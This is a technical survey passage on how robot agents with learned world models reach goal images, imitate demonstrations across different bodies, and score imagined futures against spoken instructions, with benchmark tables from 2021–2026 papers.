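Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues described an earlier agent, LEXA, in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021). LEXA explored without rewards, much as Plan2Explore does, but it also trained a second policy to reach goals. This policy practised inside the world model's rollouts, using images from the agent's past experience as goals. When a person later supplied a goal image, the policy could act at once, without a search.

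The practice needed a reward, and LEXA was tested with two. One was the similarity between the latent state and the goal. The other was the negative of the temporal distance to the goal, which a separate network learned to estimate from the number of steps between pairs of states in imagined rollouts. Temporal distance worked better for moving objects, and latent similarity worked better when the robot only had to put its own body into a pose.

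In the mug example, suppose moving the mug takes forty steps and withdrawing the arm takes five. The state with the mug on the shelf and the arm outstretched is then five steps from the goal, while the untouched table is more than forty steps away. Temporal distance gives more weight to whatever is harder to change, which in a household is often what the owner cares about. FOUNDER, a later agent that receives its tasks as text or video, also uses a temporal-distance reward. The drawback of temporal distance is that the agent learns to estimate it from practice, so the estimate may be wrong for goals unlike any the agent has tried to reach.

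### Straightening the latent paths

One can also train the encoder so that ordinary distance in the latent space comes closer to temporal distance. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, did this by penalising bends. From three successive latent states they compute two displacements, v_t = z_{t+1} − z_t and v_{t+1} = z_{t+2} − z_{t+1}, and add to the training loss

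1 − (v_t · v_{t+1}) / (‖v_t‖ ‖v_{t+1}‖)

This is 0 if the path continues in the same direction, 1 if it turns at a right angle and 2 if it doubles back. In the two rooms, an agent that uses the door walks up one side of the wall and down the other. An encoder that only copies positions gives this walk a sharp bend, with its two ends close together. The penalty trains the encoder to straighten the route, which moves the ends apart. Wang and colleagues found that distance in the straightened space closely matched the length of the shortest path in their mazes, even though they trained on recordings of inefficient routes.

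Appearance alone does not explain this. They also built a maze in which touching the right wall instantly moves the agent to the left side, so two places far apart in the picture are one step apart in time. In one of their examples, the planner uses this shortcut to reach its goal.

Straightening also makes the search easier. Instead of sampling with CEM, a planner can adjust the actions step by step in whatever direction lowers the cost, a method known as gradient descent. It is slow if the cost is very steep in some directions and almost flat in others, and the condition number κ measures this imbalance. For a simplified model with linear dynamics, z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t, Wang and colleagues prove that

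κ ≤ κ(B)² · ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε))^{2(K−1)}

Here K is the number of planning steps and ε measures how far A is from leaving the state unchanged. With five steps, the last factor is about 5 for ε = 0.1 and about 140 for ε = 0.3. The proof does not cover the neural networks used in the experiments, but their success rates also rose. The table compares plain DINO-WM with versions that add a small trained layer to the frozen encoder. All of them plan by gradient descent and replan after acting.

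| Task and distance to the goal | DINO-WM | With a trained layer | With a trained layer and straightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, 25 steps | 77% | 91% | 100% |
| U-shaped maze, 25 steps | 81% | 81% | 100% |
| Larger maze, 25 steps | 77% | 97% | 99% |
| Push-T, 25 steps | 66% | 79% | 85% |
| Larger maze, 50 steps | 65% | 72% | 88% |
| Push-T, 50 steps | 27% | 27% | 24% |

With an encoder trained from scratch, straightening raised success on the larger maze at 50 steps from 48% to 99%, but on Push-T only from 29% to 33%. This may be because straightening helps with walls, the main difficulty in mazes, but does little about the main difficulty in Push-T, where small errors in predicting contact between the pusher and the block build up until the predicted position of the block is wrong.

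Some straightening also occurs without a penalty. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder and predictor together from images, with one loss term for prediction and another that keeps the latent states spread out. On Push-T, its latent paths became steadily straighter during training and ended up straighter than those of Sobal's PLDM, even though PLDM has a loss term meant to make paths smooth. This may be because straight paths are easier to predict. LeWorldModel's latent state has only 192 numbers, which lets it plan up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

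However, straighter paths do not reliably mean better planning. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) compared several models on moving a cube, and LeWorldModel had the straightest paths on average despite a lower success rate. In the same paper, adding a training objective called state alignment improved planning on all four tasks.

An agent can plan poorly even when its latent state contains the right information. Maes and colleagues could read the agent's position in the two rooms from LeWorldModel's latent state almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.996, yet LeWorldModel planned worse there than PLDM and DINO-WM. Nguyen and colleagues tried to avoid planning by drawing a straight line from the latent state of the start to that of the goal and using a network to infer the actions between neighbouring points. The network was nearly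 perfect on neighbouring states from real recordings, but the action sequences it produced from the line were poor. This is probably because a straight line between distant latent states can pass through points that correspond to no real situation, such as a position inside the wall.

Newer vision models are not always better for planning. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Terver and colleagues in which DINOv2 was the best encoder for planning in simple navigation tasks, ahead of its successor DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2.

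Any ordinary distance is also limited because it is the same in both directions. Knocking the vase off the table takes one step, but putting the pieces back together may be impossible. Wang and colleagues suggest using measures that depend on direction, but do not include them in their experiments.

### Planning at two time scales

Even a good measure of distance does not help if the search cannot look far enough ahead. Prediction errors build up over a long rollout, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with its length. Some tasks also require the agent to move away from its goal for a while. If the goal image shows the mug on the shelf with the gripper beside it, a gripper that is already near the shelf has to move away from it to fetch the mug.

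HWM, the method in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), adds a second model that predicts further ahead in each step. To train it, the program picks a few moments from a recording and compresses the actions between each consecutive pair into a short code called a macro-action, which has only four numbers in the robot arm experiments. The second model learns, without rewards or labels, to predict the latent state at the next chosen moment from the current latent state and the macro-action.

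The system then plans in two stages. It first searches for a few macro-actions that end near the goal image, and takes the first latent state along that plan as a subgoal. It then uses the ordinary world model to search for the small movements that reach the subgoal. On the real arm, it repeats both searches at every step. In effect, it generates the kind of intermediate target that Assran and colleagues had to supply as photographs.

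The experiments used a Franka arm and about 130 hours of unlabelled robot recordings. Each goal was a single image and the gripper's final pose. Ordinary V-JEPA 2-AC planning failed in all 50 trials with a cup and all 50 with a box. The same kind of model with two time scales succeeded in 70% of trials with the cup and 60% with the box. Using two time scales also raised the success rate for opening and closing drawers from 30% to 70%. Most of the remaining failures were near misses or errors in judging depth.

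The comparison also included vision-language-action models (VLAs), policies trained on labelled robot data to map images and an instruction directly to actions. The best VLA, π0.5-DROID, succeeded in 68% of trials with the cup and 36% with the box. It had about 77 times as much training data, but it received its goals in a different form, as words, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two methods.

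HWM also did well in larger mazes with layouts it had not been trained on. For the most distant goals, PLDM alone succeeded in 44% of trials and PLDM with two time scales in 83%. HIQL, the best of the learned policies, succeeded in 48%.

A second time scale may not help every world model. Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested this by adding one to LeWorldModel while keeping the original model frozen. The table compares their Push-T results with those of HWM, which used DINO-WM as the underlying model.

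| Distance to the goal | DINO-WM | DINO-WM with HWM | LeWorldModel | LeWorldModel with a second time scale | The same, limited to familiar macro-actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 84% | 89% | 94% | 89% | – |
| 50 steps | 55% | 78% | 53% | 39% | 64% |
| 75 steps | 17% | 61% | 18% | 15% | 33% |

The simple addition made LeWorldModel worse at every distance. To find out why, Caselli and colleagues replaced the planner's subgoals with real intermediate states from the recordings. Success at 50 steps rose to 73%, so the low-level planner could follow good subgoals, and the main problem was the subgoals it received.

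They then examined the imagined plans. Given macro-actions from recordings that had actually reached the goal, the high-level model predicted the final state with an error of 0.216. With macro-actions chosen by CEM, the final error was only 0.011, but the error at the intermediate state was 0.347, four times as high as with the recorded ones. CEM had found macro-actions that took the imagined future almost exactly to the goal, but through an intermediate state that was useless as a target.

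The last column shows the results when the search was limited to variations on macro-actions from the recordings. Choosing all the subgoals at the start and following them in order worked best at 50 steps, while repeated replanning worked better at 75. Caselli and colleagues selected the best settings for each method and distance, so the figures may somewhat overstate performance. HWM also uses statistics from the training data to limit its search, and its larger underlying model may account for some of the remaining difference.

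HWM and this extension use the same latent space at both time scales. *H-JEPA* (2026) gives each level its own latent space, so that the higher level can leave out details that can't be predicted that far ahead. It reports better results than planning at a single level, with a fraction of the computation. In the kitchen example, the higher level might represent whether the mug is on the shelf but not the exact angle of each joint. This would also remove much of the problem with the outstretched arm.

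### Getting the picture, and what it contains

All these methods assume that the goal image already exists. As *Grounded World Model* points out, someone has to get a photograph of the desired end state in the actual scene before the robot can act. The owner could put the mug on the shelf, take a picture and put the mug back, but they would then have done the job themselves. This makes sense for a job that the robot will repeat every day, but much less sense for a single errand, and it's impossible when the owner can't do the job at all.

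Experiments usually avoid this problem by taking goals from recordings. Maes and colleagues, for example, take the start and goal images from the same recording, with the goal 25 steps after the start. This ensures that the goal is reachable and that the camera, objects and background are the same in both images. When an owner takes a photo in the morning to use as a goal in the evening, neither is guaranteed, so the published success rates probably describe favourable conditions.

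A photograph also shows things the owner did not mean to ask for, such as where the arm was, whether the curtains were open and how the tea towel hung. The cost function compares whole latent states, so anything the encoder records becomes part of the task. In the Push-T experiments of Zhou and colleagues, an attempt counted as a success only if both the block and the pusher matched their positions in the goal image. In a home, few people would care where the robot's hand ends up once the mug is on the shelf.

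Encoders also leave out details, sometimes ones that matter for the task. LeWorldModel reacted much less to a sudden change in an object's colour than to an object jumping to another place, which helps when the lighting changes. But when Maes and colleagues tried to read the angle of a robot's gripper from LeWorldModel's latent state, the correlation was only 0.21, compared with 0.92 for DINO-WM. All the models they tested also had trouble with the orientation of a cube. So if the owner's photo shows the mug's handle pointing left, the agent may put the mug on the shelf with the handle pointing in any direction.

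An image of the end state can't express some wishes about how the agent gets there. The owner's photo shows the vase standing in its place, so the planner favors rollouts that end with it there. But the planner doesn't penalize rollouts in which the agent knocks the vase over and sets it upright again, or carries the mug too fast. Intermediate images can specify parts of the route, but each one has to come from somewhere and adds incidental details of its own. LAGO gets its subgoals from a sentence instead, and *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) reports that it outperformed planners that received goal images.

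## Giving the agent a demonstration

A demonstration can specify a route as well as an end state. When the owner lifts the mug, carries it round the vase and sets it on the shelf, the recording includes the detour, which a photo of the finished scene leaves out. It also includes the owner's hand and speed, and any hesitation, so somebody has to decide which of these the agent should reproduce.

### Actions, states and visits

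The most literal approach is to copy the demonstrator's actions. If the recording includes motor commands, a network can learn to output the command that the demonstrator gave in each situation. This method, called behaviour cloning, does not need a world model. Its main weakness is that errors compound. A small mistake takes the agent into a situation slightly unlike any in the recording, where its next action is likely to be worse. *DITTO* (DeMoss, Duckworth and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2010 result that the reward lost this way can grow with the square of the episode's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the lost reward.

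Cloning also needs commands that suit the agent's body. A video of the owner's hand contains no motor commands, and a robot with a two-fingered gripper could not use the hand's muscle signals even if it had them.

The agent can instead treat a demonstration as a series of states to pass through, such as the mug on the table, then in the air beside the vase, then on the shelf. It finds its own way from each state to the next. Alternatively, the agent can ignore the order and try to spend the same proportion of its time in each state as the demonstrator does. This suits activities such as running, which has no end state and repeats the same poses with every stride.

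Following the states in a demonstration and matching the demonstrator's state visits both suit an agent with a world model, because the agent can predict what its own actions do. It can search for actions that reproduce what the demonstration shows, so a video without action labels may be enough. One can also try to infer the reward that the demonstrator was pursuing, but many rewards usually fit the same behaviour.

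### Following a series of pictures

In *Zero-Shot Visual Imitation*, Pathak, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2018) built an early agent of this kind. It first explored without an expert, then trained a network that takes the current image and a goal image and outputs the actions leading from one to the other. Any image the agent had collected could serve as a goal, because the agent had also recorded the actions that led to it.

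Different actions often have the same result. A robot stuck in a corner sees much the same thing whether it tries to turn or to move forward, yet the recording contains only one of these actions, and ordinary training would penalise the other. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict the next image from the current one and an action, and added a penalty for the difference between the predicted and the actual result. An action that differs from the recorded one but has the same result then receives only a small penalty. The agent used these predictions only in training and did not plan with them.

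To imitate a demonstration, the agent takes the demonstration's first image as its goal and acts until a separate network, the goal recogniser, classifies the agent as close enough to it. The agent then moves on to the next image. The goal recogniser also learned from exploration, by treating images a few actions apart as close and all others as far.

The agent controlled a Baxter robot that had made about 60,000 random moves with a rope. It had never seen a knot, but after watching a person tie one, it succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 36% for an earlier method without the penalty. Both figures are uncertain by about ten percentage points. A wheeled robot used every fifth image of a demonstration to try to follow routes on an office floor it had never visited. It passed every landmark in two of three runs on a maze-like route and in two of three on a longer loop, but failed in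 all three additional runs of the loop under different lighting.

Better exploration also made the agent better at imitation, since an agent that has never moved between rooms cannot easily follow a demonstrator who does. In a simulated building, agents trained on data from curiosity-driven exploration followed a demonstration for 78% of its length, while agents trained on random movement followed it for 69%. On a new map, the figures were 47% and 39%.

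The demonstration must look as it would through the robot's own camera, which seriously limits the method for household use. To show the wheeled robot a route, somebody had to record it from the robot's point of view.

### Translating between bodies

When the demonstrator has a different body from the agent, that body takes up part of every frame. An agent that compares whole latent states will treat the demonstrator's arm as part of the goal, even though its own arm can never look the same. In *Demo-JEPA*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by encoding a video of one robot arm with V-JEPA 2.1, a successor to the encoder that Assran and colleagues used. They gave the resulting latent states as goals to a planner controlling a different arm. The planner failed on every task, in simulation and on real robots.

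They address this with a network that translates the demonstration into goals for the robot's own body. They call it the Dreamer Predictor, although it is not part of the Dreamer agent. It takes three images: the robot's current view, the demonstration frame for the same stage of the task, and a demonstration frame from slightly later. One part of the network relates the robot's view to the matching demonstration frame, and another identifies what changes between the two demonstration frames. The network then predicts the latent state the robot should be in at the later moment.

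It learns this from pairs of recordings in which two different arms do the same task. If z_later is the latent state that the robot's own arm actually reached, training minimises

‖ẑ_goal − z_later‖²

where ẑ_goal is the network's prediction. This stage uses only video. The researchers train the world model on the robot's own recordings, which include its actions, and then adjust it so that its predictions agree better with the translated goals.

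When the robot performs a task, the procedure is as follows:

1. The network translates the current pair of demonstration frames into a latent goal.
2. CEM searches for actions whose predicted result is close to this goal.
3. The robot carries out the first action and encodes what it now sees.
4. If the distance to the goal is below a fixed threshold, the robot moves on to the next pair of frames. Otherwise it keeps the same goal and plans again.

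The threshold keeps a slow robot from falling behind a fast demonstrator. Assran and colleagues' planner instead switched subgoal images on a fixed schedule.

In simulation, a Franka arm followed videos of a Sawyer arm. In the laboratory, a real Franka followed videos of a UR5e. He et al. compared Demo-JEPA with VPP, a policy that uses features from a video-prediction model, and XSkill, which matches videos to a library of learned skills. For familiar tasks, the training data included both paired videos and recordings of the Franka's actions. For other tasks it included paired videos but no action data, and for new tasks it included neither. Each task had 30 attempts in simulation or 20 on the real arm.

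| Method | Simulation: familiar | Simulation: no action data | Simulation: new | Real arm: familiar | Real arm: no action data | Real arm: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPP | 47% | 28% | 4% | 65% | 53% | 0% |
| XSkill | 39% | 17% | 3% | 45% | 40% | 5% |
| Demo-JEPA | 31% | 45% | 36% | 43% | 55% | 25% |
| Same world model, with goals recorded on the Franka itself | 34% | 55% | 42% | 55% | 58% | 28% |

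VPP was better on familiar tasks but almost always failed on new ones. Demo-JEPA succeeded about a third of the time on new tasks in simulation and a quarter of the time on the real arm, although the real-arm test included only two new tasks, removing a pot lid and removing a pepper.

The last row shows how well planning works with perfectly translated goals, which would not exist in practice. Demo-JEPA is at most 12 percentage points behind, so most of its failures probably come from the world model and the planner. In simulation, Demo-JEPA did worse on familiar tasks than on others. The same happened with perfectly translated goals, so the familiar tasks, such as changing a television channel, were probably just harder for this planner.

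The main drawback is the need for paired recordings. In simulation, the researchers produced them by making the Franka replay the Sawyer's gripper movements. For the real arms, they recorded the demonstrations separately, then used another network to match frames that showed the same stage of a task. The translator for the real arms needed 4,508 recordings of 22 tasks. In simulation, covering more tasks helped more than having more recordings of each task. Success on new tasks was 27% with a fifth of the recordings for each task, but 18% with all the recordings for a fifth of the tasks.

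The bodies in these experiments were also fairly similar. The two real arms had the same model of gripper, and the cameras stood in roughly similar places. A demonstration by a human hand would be a harder test. The Franka's own recordings came from a motion planner in simulation and from people steering the real arm, so it is unclear how well the method would work for an agent that had only explored.

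### A task vector from one demonstration

An agent with a forward-backward (FB) representation can imitate much faster, by matching the demonstrator's state visits. As described earlier, an FB agent turns a reward r into a task vector z by averaging B(s)r(s) over its training data, then follows the policy that z identifies. Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, noticed that the same procedure works for demonstrations, given a suitable reward.

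Let ρ(s) be the share of state s in the training data, and ρₑ(s) the share of time that the expert spends there. Define the reward as

r(s) = ρₑ(s) / ρ(s)

This is high wherever the expert goes more often than the training data did. Substituting it into the formula for the task vector gives

z = Σₛ ρ(s) · [ρₑ(s)/ρ(s)] · B(s) = Σₛ ρₑ(s) · B(s)

The training distribution cancels out. What remains is the average of B over the states in the demonstration, so for a demonstration of ℓ states the agent computes

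z = (1/ℓ) · Σₜ B(sₜ)

It needs neither the expert's actions nor any further training, only one pass of the demonstrated states through B.

The result is only as precise as the features in B. If B had only the two features from the earlier line example, an agent shown an expert standing still at position 1 would again walk past it to the end of the line.

Averaging also discards the order of the states. A film of the mug going up to the shelf and the same film played backwards contain the same images, so they would give the same z. This did not matter in Pirotta and colleagues' experiments, because the states included velocities, which distinguish upward from downward movement. For other cases, they suggest training B on pairs of successive states.

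They tested several ways of using an FB model on 21 tasks involving a maze and three simulated bodies: a walker, a cheetah and a quadruped. The training data came from exploration without rewards. Each method then received one expert demonstration, and its score is the percentage of the expert's return that it achieved.

| Method | What it takes from the demonstration | Score | Time to produce a policy |
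|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Actions | 31% | 3 hours 14 minutes |
| TD3-IL, which runs reinforcement learning for each demonstration | A reward for doing what the expert did | 70% | 7 hours 3 minutes |
| FB, average of B | State visits | 69% | Under 5 seconds |
| FB, choosing the policy that best explains the expert's actions | Actions | 68% | 1 minute |
| FB, aiming at the state ten steps ahead | States in order | 77% | – |

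FB with a simple average did about as well as seven hours of reinforcement learning. Plain cloning and the FB version of cloning both use the expert's actions, but plain cloning can choose any policy, and one demonstration doesn't provide enough information to pick out a good one. The FB version chooses only among policies that are roughly optimal for some reward, which makes the same demonstration much more useful.

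The best FB method follows the demonstration's states in order, setting z = B(s) at each step for the state ten steps ahead. This lets it imitate behaviour that changes over time, such as a sequence of yoga poses, which no single task vector can describe. However, it has nothing to follow once the demonstration ends, and its small lead disappeared when the agent started from different positions than the expert did.

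The expert and the agent had the same body in all these tests, and the agent received exact positions and speeds instead of images. The results therefore show how quickly a reward-free model can turn a demonstration into a policy, but not whether it could learn from a video of somebody else.

An agent can compress a demonstration even further, into a single goal state. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2025), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, argue that one such state can summarise many useful tasks. Their agent, CIRL, trains without rewards or demonstrations by proposing goals to itself and learning to reach them. Given one demonstration, it infers a goal state and tries to reach it. CIRL did better than earlier zero-shot imitation methods on their control tasks. But in the mug example, the inferred goal would presumably be the mug on the shelf, and the detour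 round the vase would be lost.

### Imitating inside a world model

An agent can also use its world model to practise imitation. Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2021) introduced such an agent, V-MAIL, in *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models*. V-MAIL trains a classifier, called the discriminator, to distinguish latent states and actions in the demonstrations from those in the agent's own rollouts. The policy earns a reward for rollouts that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. As the policy and discriminator improve together, the distribution of states and actions the policy visits approaches the expert's. After learning several tasks, V-MAIL could learn a new one from a few demonstrations without acting in the environment again.

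Rafailov and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse than the expert such an agent can be:

|J(expert) − J(agent)| ≤ R/(1 − γ) · D + α · R/(1 − γ)²

Here J is the expected return, R is the highest reward per step, and γ is the discount factor. D measures how much the agent's visits inside the model differ from the expert's, and α is the largest error in the model's predictions of the next state. Even if the agent imitates the expert perfectly inside the model, so that D = 0, the second term remains. If γ is 0.99, the highest possible return is 100R, and a prediction error of 1% makes the second term 100R as well. The bound then guarantees nothing, though agents often do far better in practice than such worst-case bounds suggest.

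A discriminator is awkward to train, because it keeps looking for differences even after the policy has matched the expert. DeMoss and colleagues replaced it with a direct comparison. Their agent, DITTO, starts each rollout from a state in the demonstration. At every later step it compares its own latent state z with the expert's latent state zᴱ at the same moment, and receives the reward

r = (zᴱ · z) / max(‖zᴱ‖, ‖z‖)²

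DITTO's reward is 1 when the agent's state is identical to the expert's and 0 when the two state vectors point in unrelated directions. If the agent drifts away from the expert in imagination, it can get more reward by returning, so it can learn to recover from mistakes. Behaviour cloning doesn't train this skill. DITTO outperformed the other methods tested on difficult Atari games, using only recorded data. Recordings of any quality can help to train its world model, because the model only has to learn what actions do.

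V-MAIL and DITTO still need the expert's actions, since their world models use past actions to infer the current latent state. *Action Inference by Maximising Evidence* (Zhang, Becker-Ehmck and colleagues, 2023) removed this requirement. Its method, AIME, trains a world model on the agent's own experience and then freezes it. Given a video, AIME looks for a policy whose actions would make the frames most likely under the model.

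For each frame oₜ, the policy proposes the action aₜ₋₁ that might have led to it. The world model predicts the next latent state from this action, then corrects its prediction after seeing the frame. AIME trains the policy to maximise

Σₜ [ log p(oₜ | sₜ) − KL(corrected state ‖ predicted state) ]

The first term is high when the latent state explains the frame well. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model had to correct its prediction. Suppose the video shows the gripper moving left. If the policy proposes a move to the right, the next frame differs from the prediction, so the correction is large and the total falls. As in Dreamer, the program can calculate how to change the action to raise the total.

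AIME needs only actions that would produce the same picture, even if the expert used different ones. For example, somebody pushing against a wall looks the same however hard they push.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on the simulated walker and cheetah. One of their world models learned only from data gathered by Plan2Explore, so its results are the most direct test of imitation by an agent that explores without rewards. With this model, AIME did much better on the walker than a standard method that guesses the action between each pair of frames and then learns to copy those guesses. In another test, with a model trained on mixed experience, AIME learned to run from as few as two demonstrations. When there were few demonstrations, it also beat behaviour cloning, although behaviour cloning was given the true actions.

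AIME worked less well on the cheetah and with world models trained on random movement. Visual distractions also lowered its score, from 12 to about 4 out of 100 on one set of walker data. AIME requires the demonstrator to have the same body and camera position as the agent. The paper calls the method zero-shot because the agent does not act in the environment or retrain its world model after seeing the demonstration, but training the policy takes five hours or more on an older graphics card.

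### Keeping the effect and dropping the demonstrator

A method can record only what happened to the objects, instead of translating the demonstrator's body into the agent's. *Keep the Effect, Drop the Actor* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called PEWAM, which turns a demonstration into an "effect program" with three parts: the paths of points on each object, two points where the gripper or hand held the object, and the final arrangement. For the mug, the program would include the detour round the vase but nothing about the owner's arm.

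PEWAM is a single network trained to generate the objects' motion, the gripper's motion, the robot's actions and the final arrangement together. To carry out a program, it holds the objects' motion and final arrangement fixed and generates the rest. It executes four actions, observes the scene and generates the remainder again. Unlike an agent that has only explored, it learned from robot demonstrations of other tasks, which included the robot's actions.

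In simulation, PEWAM completed 40 of 90 episodes on three tasks missing from its training data: 27 of 30 with a bowl, 12 of 30 with a bottle and 1 of 30 with a stove knob. The knob barely moves, so an effect program has little to describe. The best published alternative completed 19 episodes, all with the knob. Versions of PEWAM's network that received a goal image or a sentence completed none. When Hu and colleagues gave PEWAM only the final arrangement, it completed 49. The route to that arrangement apparently added little here, and the tasks may not have needed one.

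The same program also worked on three other arms without retraining. PEWAM completed 27 of 30 bowl episodes on the arm it had trained with, and between 16 and 24 of 30 on each of the others. This depended on converting each arm's joint angles into the equivalent angles for the original arm. Without the conversion, the three other arms together completed 1 of 90 episodes.

The most relevant test for a household used videos of people. A person did each of four tasks once in front of a depth camera and clicked on the objects in the first frame, and tracking software followed the objects through the video. A real Franka arm then completed 36 of 40 attempts, compared with 22 when it received only the last frame as a goal image. The researchers had adapted the model with 156 robot demonstrations, but none of these showed the four tasks. They could also edit the program. When they moved a cube's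 destination ten centimetres to either side, the arm succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts.

Describing actions by their effects can also let ordinary cloning use demonstrations from a different device. In *Imitation from Heterogeneous Demonstrations using Grounded Latent-Action World Models*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026) train a world model that gives actions with the same effect the same internal code, whichever device performed them. They used 100 labelled demonstrations per task from a robot arm and 400 unlabelled ones from a floating gripper. The model assigned codes to all of them, and a cloning policy learned to predict the codes and convert them into commands for the arm. This improved success rates by an average of 48% over five tasks.

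*CLAW* (Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) goes further and learns both the codes and the world model from video without any action labels. The code for an action could become a copy of the next frame, which would make prediction easy without capturing the action. To prevent this, *CLAW* penalises any code from which the model can predict the next frame without using the current one. The agent still needs a small set of labelled videos to turn codes into real commands.

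A policy trained on CLAW's codes from unlabelled expert videos collected wood in a simple survival game in 86% of attempts, compared with 25% for random actions. With a simulated robot arm, it closed a drawer in 42% of attempts (14.5% for random actions), opened one in 13.5% (2.5%) and pushed a button in 15% (8%). Learning precise robot control from video alone is evidently still difficult.

### When to copy the actions

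If the robot has the same body as the demonstrator and starts in the same position, it is hard to do better than replaying the recorded actions. In the simulated tasks where PEWAM completed 40 of 90 episodes, replay completed 87. Replay requires no understanding of the task, and nothing in those episodes differed from the recording.

A small disturbance reverses the result. Hu and colleagues pushed the bowl or bottle five centimetres to one side during the task and counted successes out of 60:

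| Method | Undisturbed | After a push |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recorded actions | 57 | 6 |
| PEWAM | 39 | 23 |
| PEWAM, counting any movement of the object as progress | 39 | 7 |

The last row shows that looking at the scene again is not enough. The push moves the bowl, so the program appears to have advanced and the robot skips the grasp. PEWAM normally avoids this by counting movement as progress only after the gripper has closed.

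A method can also adapt the demonstrator's motion to a new scene instead of replaying it. Instant Policy does this from a single demonstration, and completed 575 of 720 episodes across 24 tasks in another simulator. PEWAM completed 160 in that simulator, and 108 without a program. Describing a task by its effect makes imitation possible in more situations, but the robot must still be good at producing that effect.

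He et al. ran a more controlled comparison, keeping Demo-JEPA's translated goals but replacing its planner with a policy trained to copy recorded actions. On the real arm, the copying policy succeeded in 65% of attempts at familiar tasks, compared with 43% for the planner. It also did better on tasks with paired videos but no action data, by 73% to 55%. On new tasks, the planner did better, by 25% to 15%, and by 36% to 18% in simulation. Recorded actions seem to help most when the new task is similar enough to the old ones for the same movements to work.

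Copying is also the natural choice when the movement itself is the task, such as waving or dancing, because an effect program has no objects to follow. For the mug, copying could work well if the owner steered the robot's own arm through the job once and always left the mug and vase in the same places. If their positions change from day to day, the robot needs to work out its own actions.

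## Scoring imagined futures against a sentence

A goal photo has to exist before the robot can act, but the owner can say "Put the mug on the shelf" from another room. A world model trained on images and actions contains no words, so it can't be used on its own to check whether an imagined future fits the request. Researchers call the connection between words and recognisable situations grounding. One way to supply it is to leave the world model unchanged and add a second component that scores each imagined future against the sentence. The planner then searches as before, but uses these scores to choose between futures.

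### Comparing a clip with a sentence

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, an image or a video clip. Some vision-language models (VLMs), which learn from images or video together with text, produce embeddings for both the visual input and the text. They are trained to give a clip and its description similar embeddings, usually so that people can find videos by typing a query.

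The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the owner's sentence became (3, 4). One rollout, in which the mug reaches the shelf, becomes (4, 3). Another, in which the arm picks up the vase, becomes (5, 0). All three lists have length 5, so the similarities are

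(3·4 + 4·3) / 25 = 0.96 for moving the mug

(3·5 + 4·0) / 25 = 0.60 for picking up the vase

The planner chooses the first. It uses only the order of the scores, and no particular score means the task is done. If every rollout leaves the mug on the table, the planner still carries out the highest-scoring one.

### A world model built around a video-language encoder

*Grounded World Model* starts from an embedding model that already connects video with text and trains a world model to predict in that model's latent space, instead of training a world model first and aligning its latent states with language afterwards. The Grounded World Model (GWM) uses two parts of the eight-billion-parameter embedding model and keeps both frozen. The vision encoder E produces a detailed latent state, and the readout B compresses that state into a single embedding.

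The planner scores a candidate sequence of actions as follows:

1. A renderer R draws the robot arm as it would look at five later moments if it carried out the actions. Everything except the arm is black.
2. The encoder turns the current camera image and the five drawings into a latent state.
3. A learned predictor P converts this into the latent state of the video that should follow, including what happens to the objects.
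4. The readout turns the predicted video into one embedding and the instruction, together with the current image, into another.
5. The cost is the negative of their cosine similarity.

For an image o, actions a and instruction ℓ, this gives

Cost(a) = −cos( B(P(E(o, R(a)))), B(ℓ, E(o)) )

Only P is trained, to minimise the squared difference between the latent state it predicts and the one E computes from the real video. This needs recordings of video and actions, the camera's position and a model of the robot's joints, but no rewards, success labels or sentences. The knowledge of language comes from the embedding model, which other researchers had already trained on videos with text.

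The robot's commands are already numbers, but the encoder was trained on a great many pictures and no joint angles. Drawing the actions makes use of that training.

### Understanding without new movements

The researchers built a simulated benchmark, WISER, to test whether the score identifies the right future. Each scene has four cubes and three printed pictures on a table, and each instruction describes one cube and the picture to put it on. Identifying them may require knowledge of food, animals, landmarks or numbers. The training and test sets each contain 288 tasks, 12 in each of 24 knowledge categories. The test tasks use new pictures, cube colours and descriptions but require the same 12 movements as the training tasks.

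Once a second, the planner retrieved 12 demonstrated motions that suited the arm's current position, scored them and carried out the beginning of the best one. Because the planner did not have to generate its own movements, WISER separates understanding from motor skill. Choosing a motion at random would solve about 8% of the tasks.

GWM solved 92% of the training tasks and 87% of the held-out ones. Ten vision-language-action models (VLAs) trained on the same 1,728 demonstrations averaged 90% on the training tasks but only 22% on the held-out ones, where the best reached 47%. The VLAs still moved competently, but often to the wrong cube or picture.

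The comparison is somewhat biased in GWM's favor. For the 87% figure, a program split each instruction into a picking part and a placing part, and the gripper's contact sensor determined which part applied. GWM solved 73% when given the whole instruction, probably because each prediction covers only three seconds, so an early one may show the grasp but not the placement. Splitting the instructions lowered the best VLA's score from 47% to 30%. Even without the split, GWM scored far higher than any of the VLAs.

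Changing one part of the system at a time shows where the result comes from:

| Version | Held-out tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Real future video in place of predictions | 93% |
| GWM | 87% |
| Predicting the final embedding directly | 61% |
| Actions as numbers, with a learned encoder | 24% |
| Generating a video of each future, then encoding it | 17% |
| No prediction, only the drawings of the arm | 9% |

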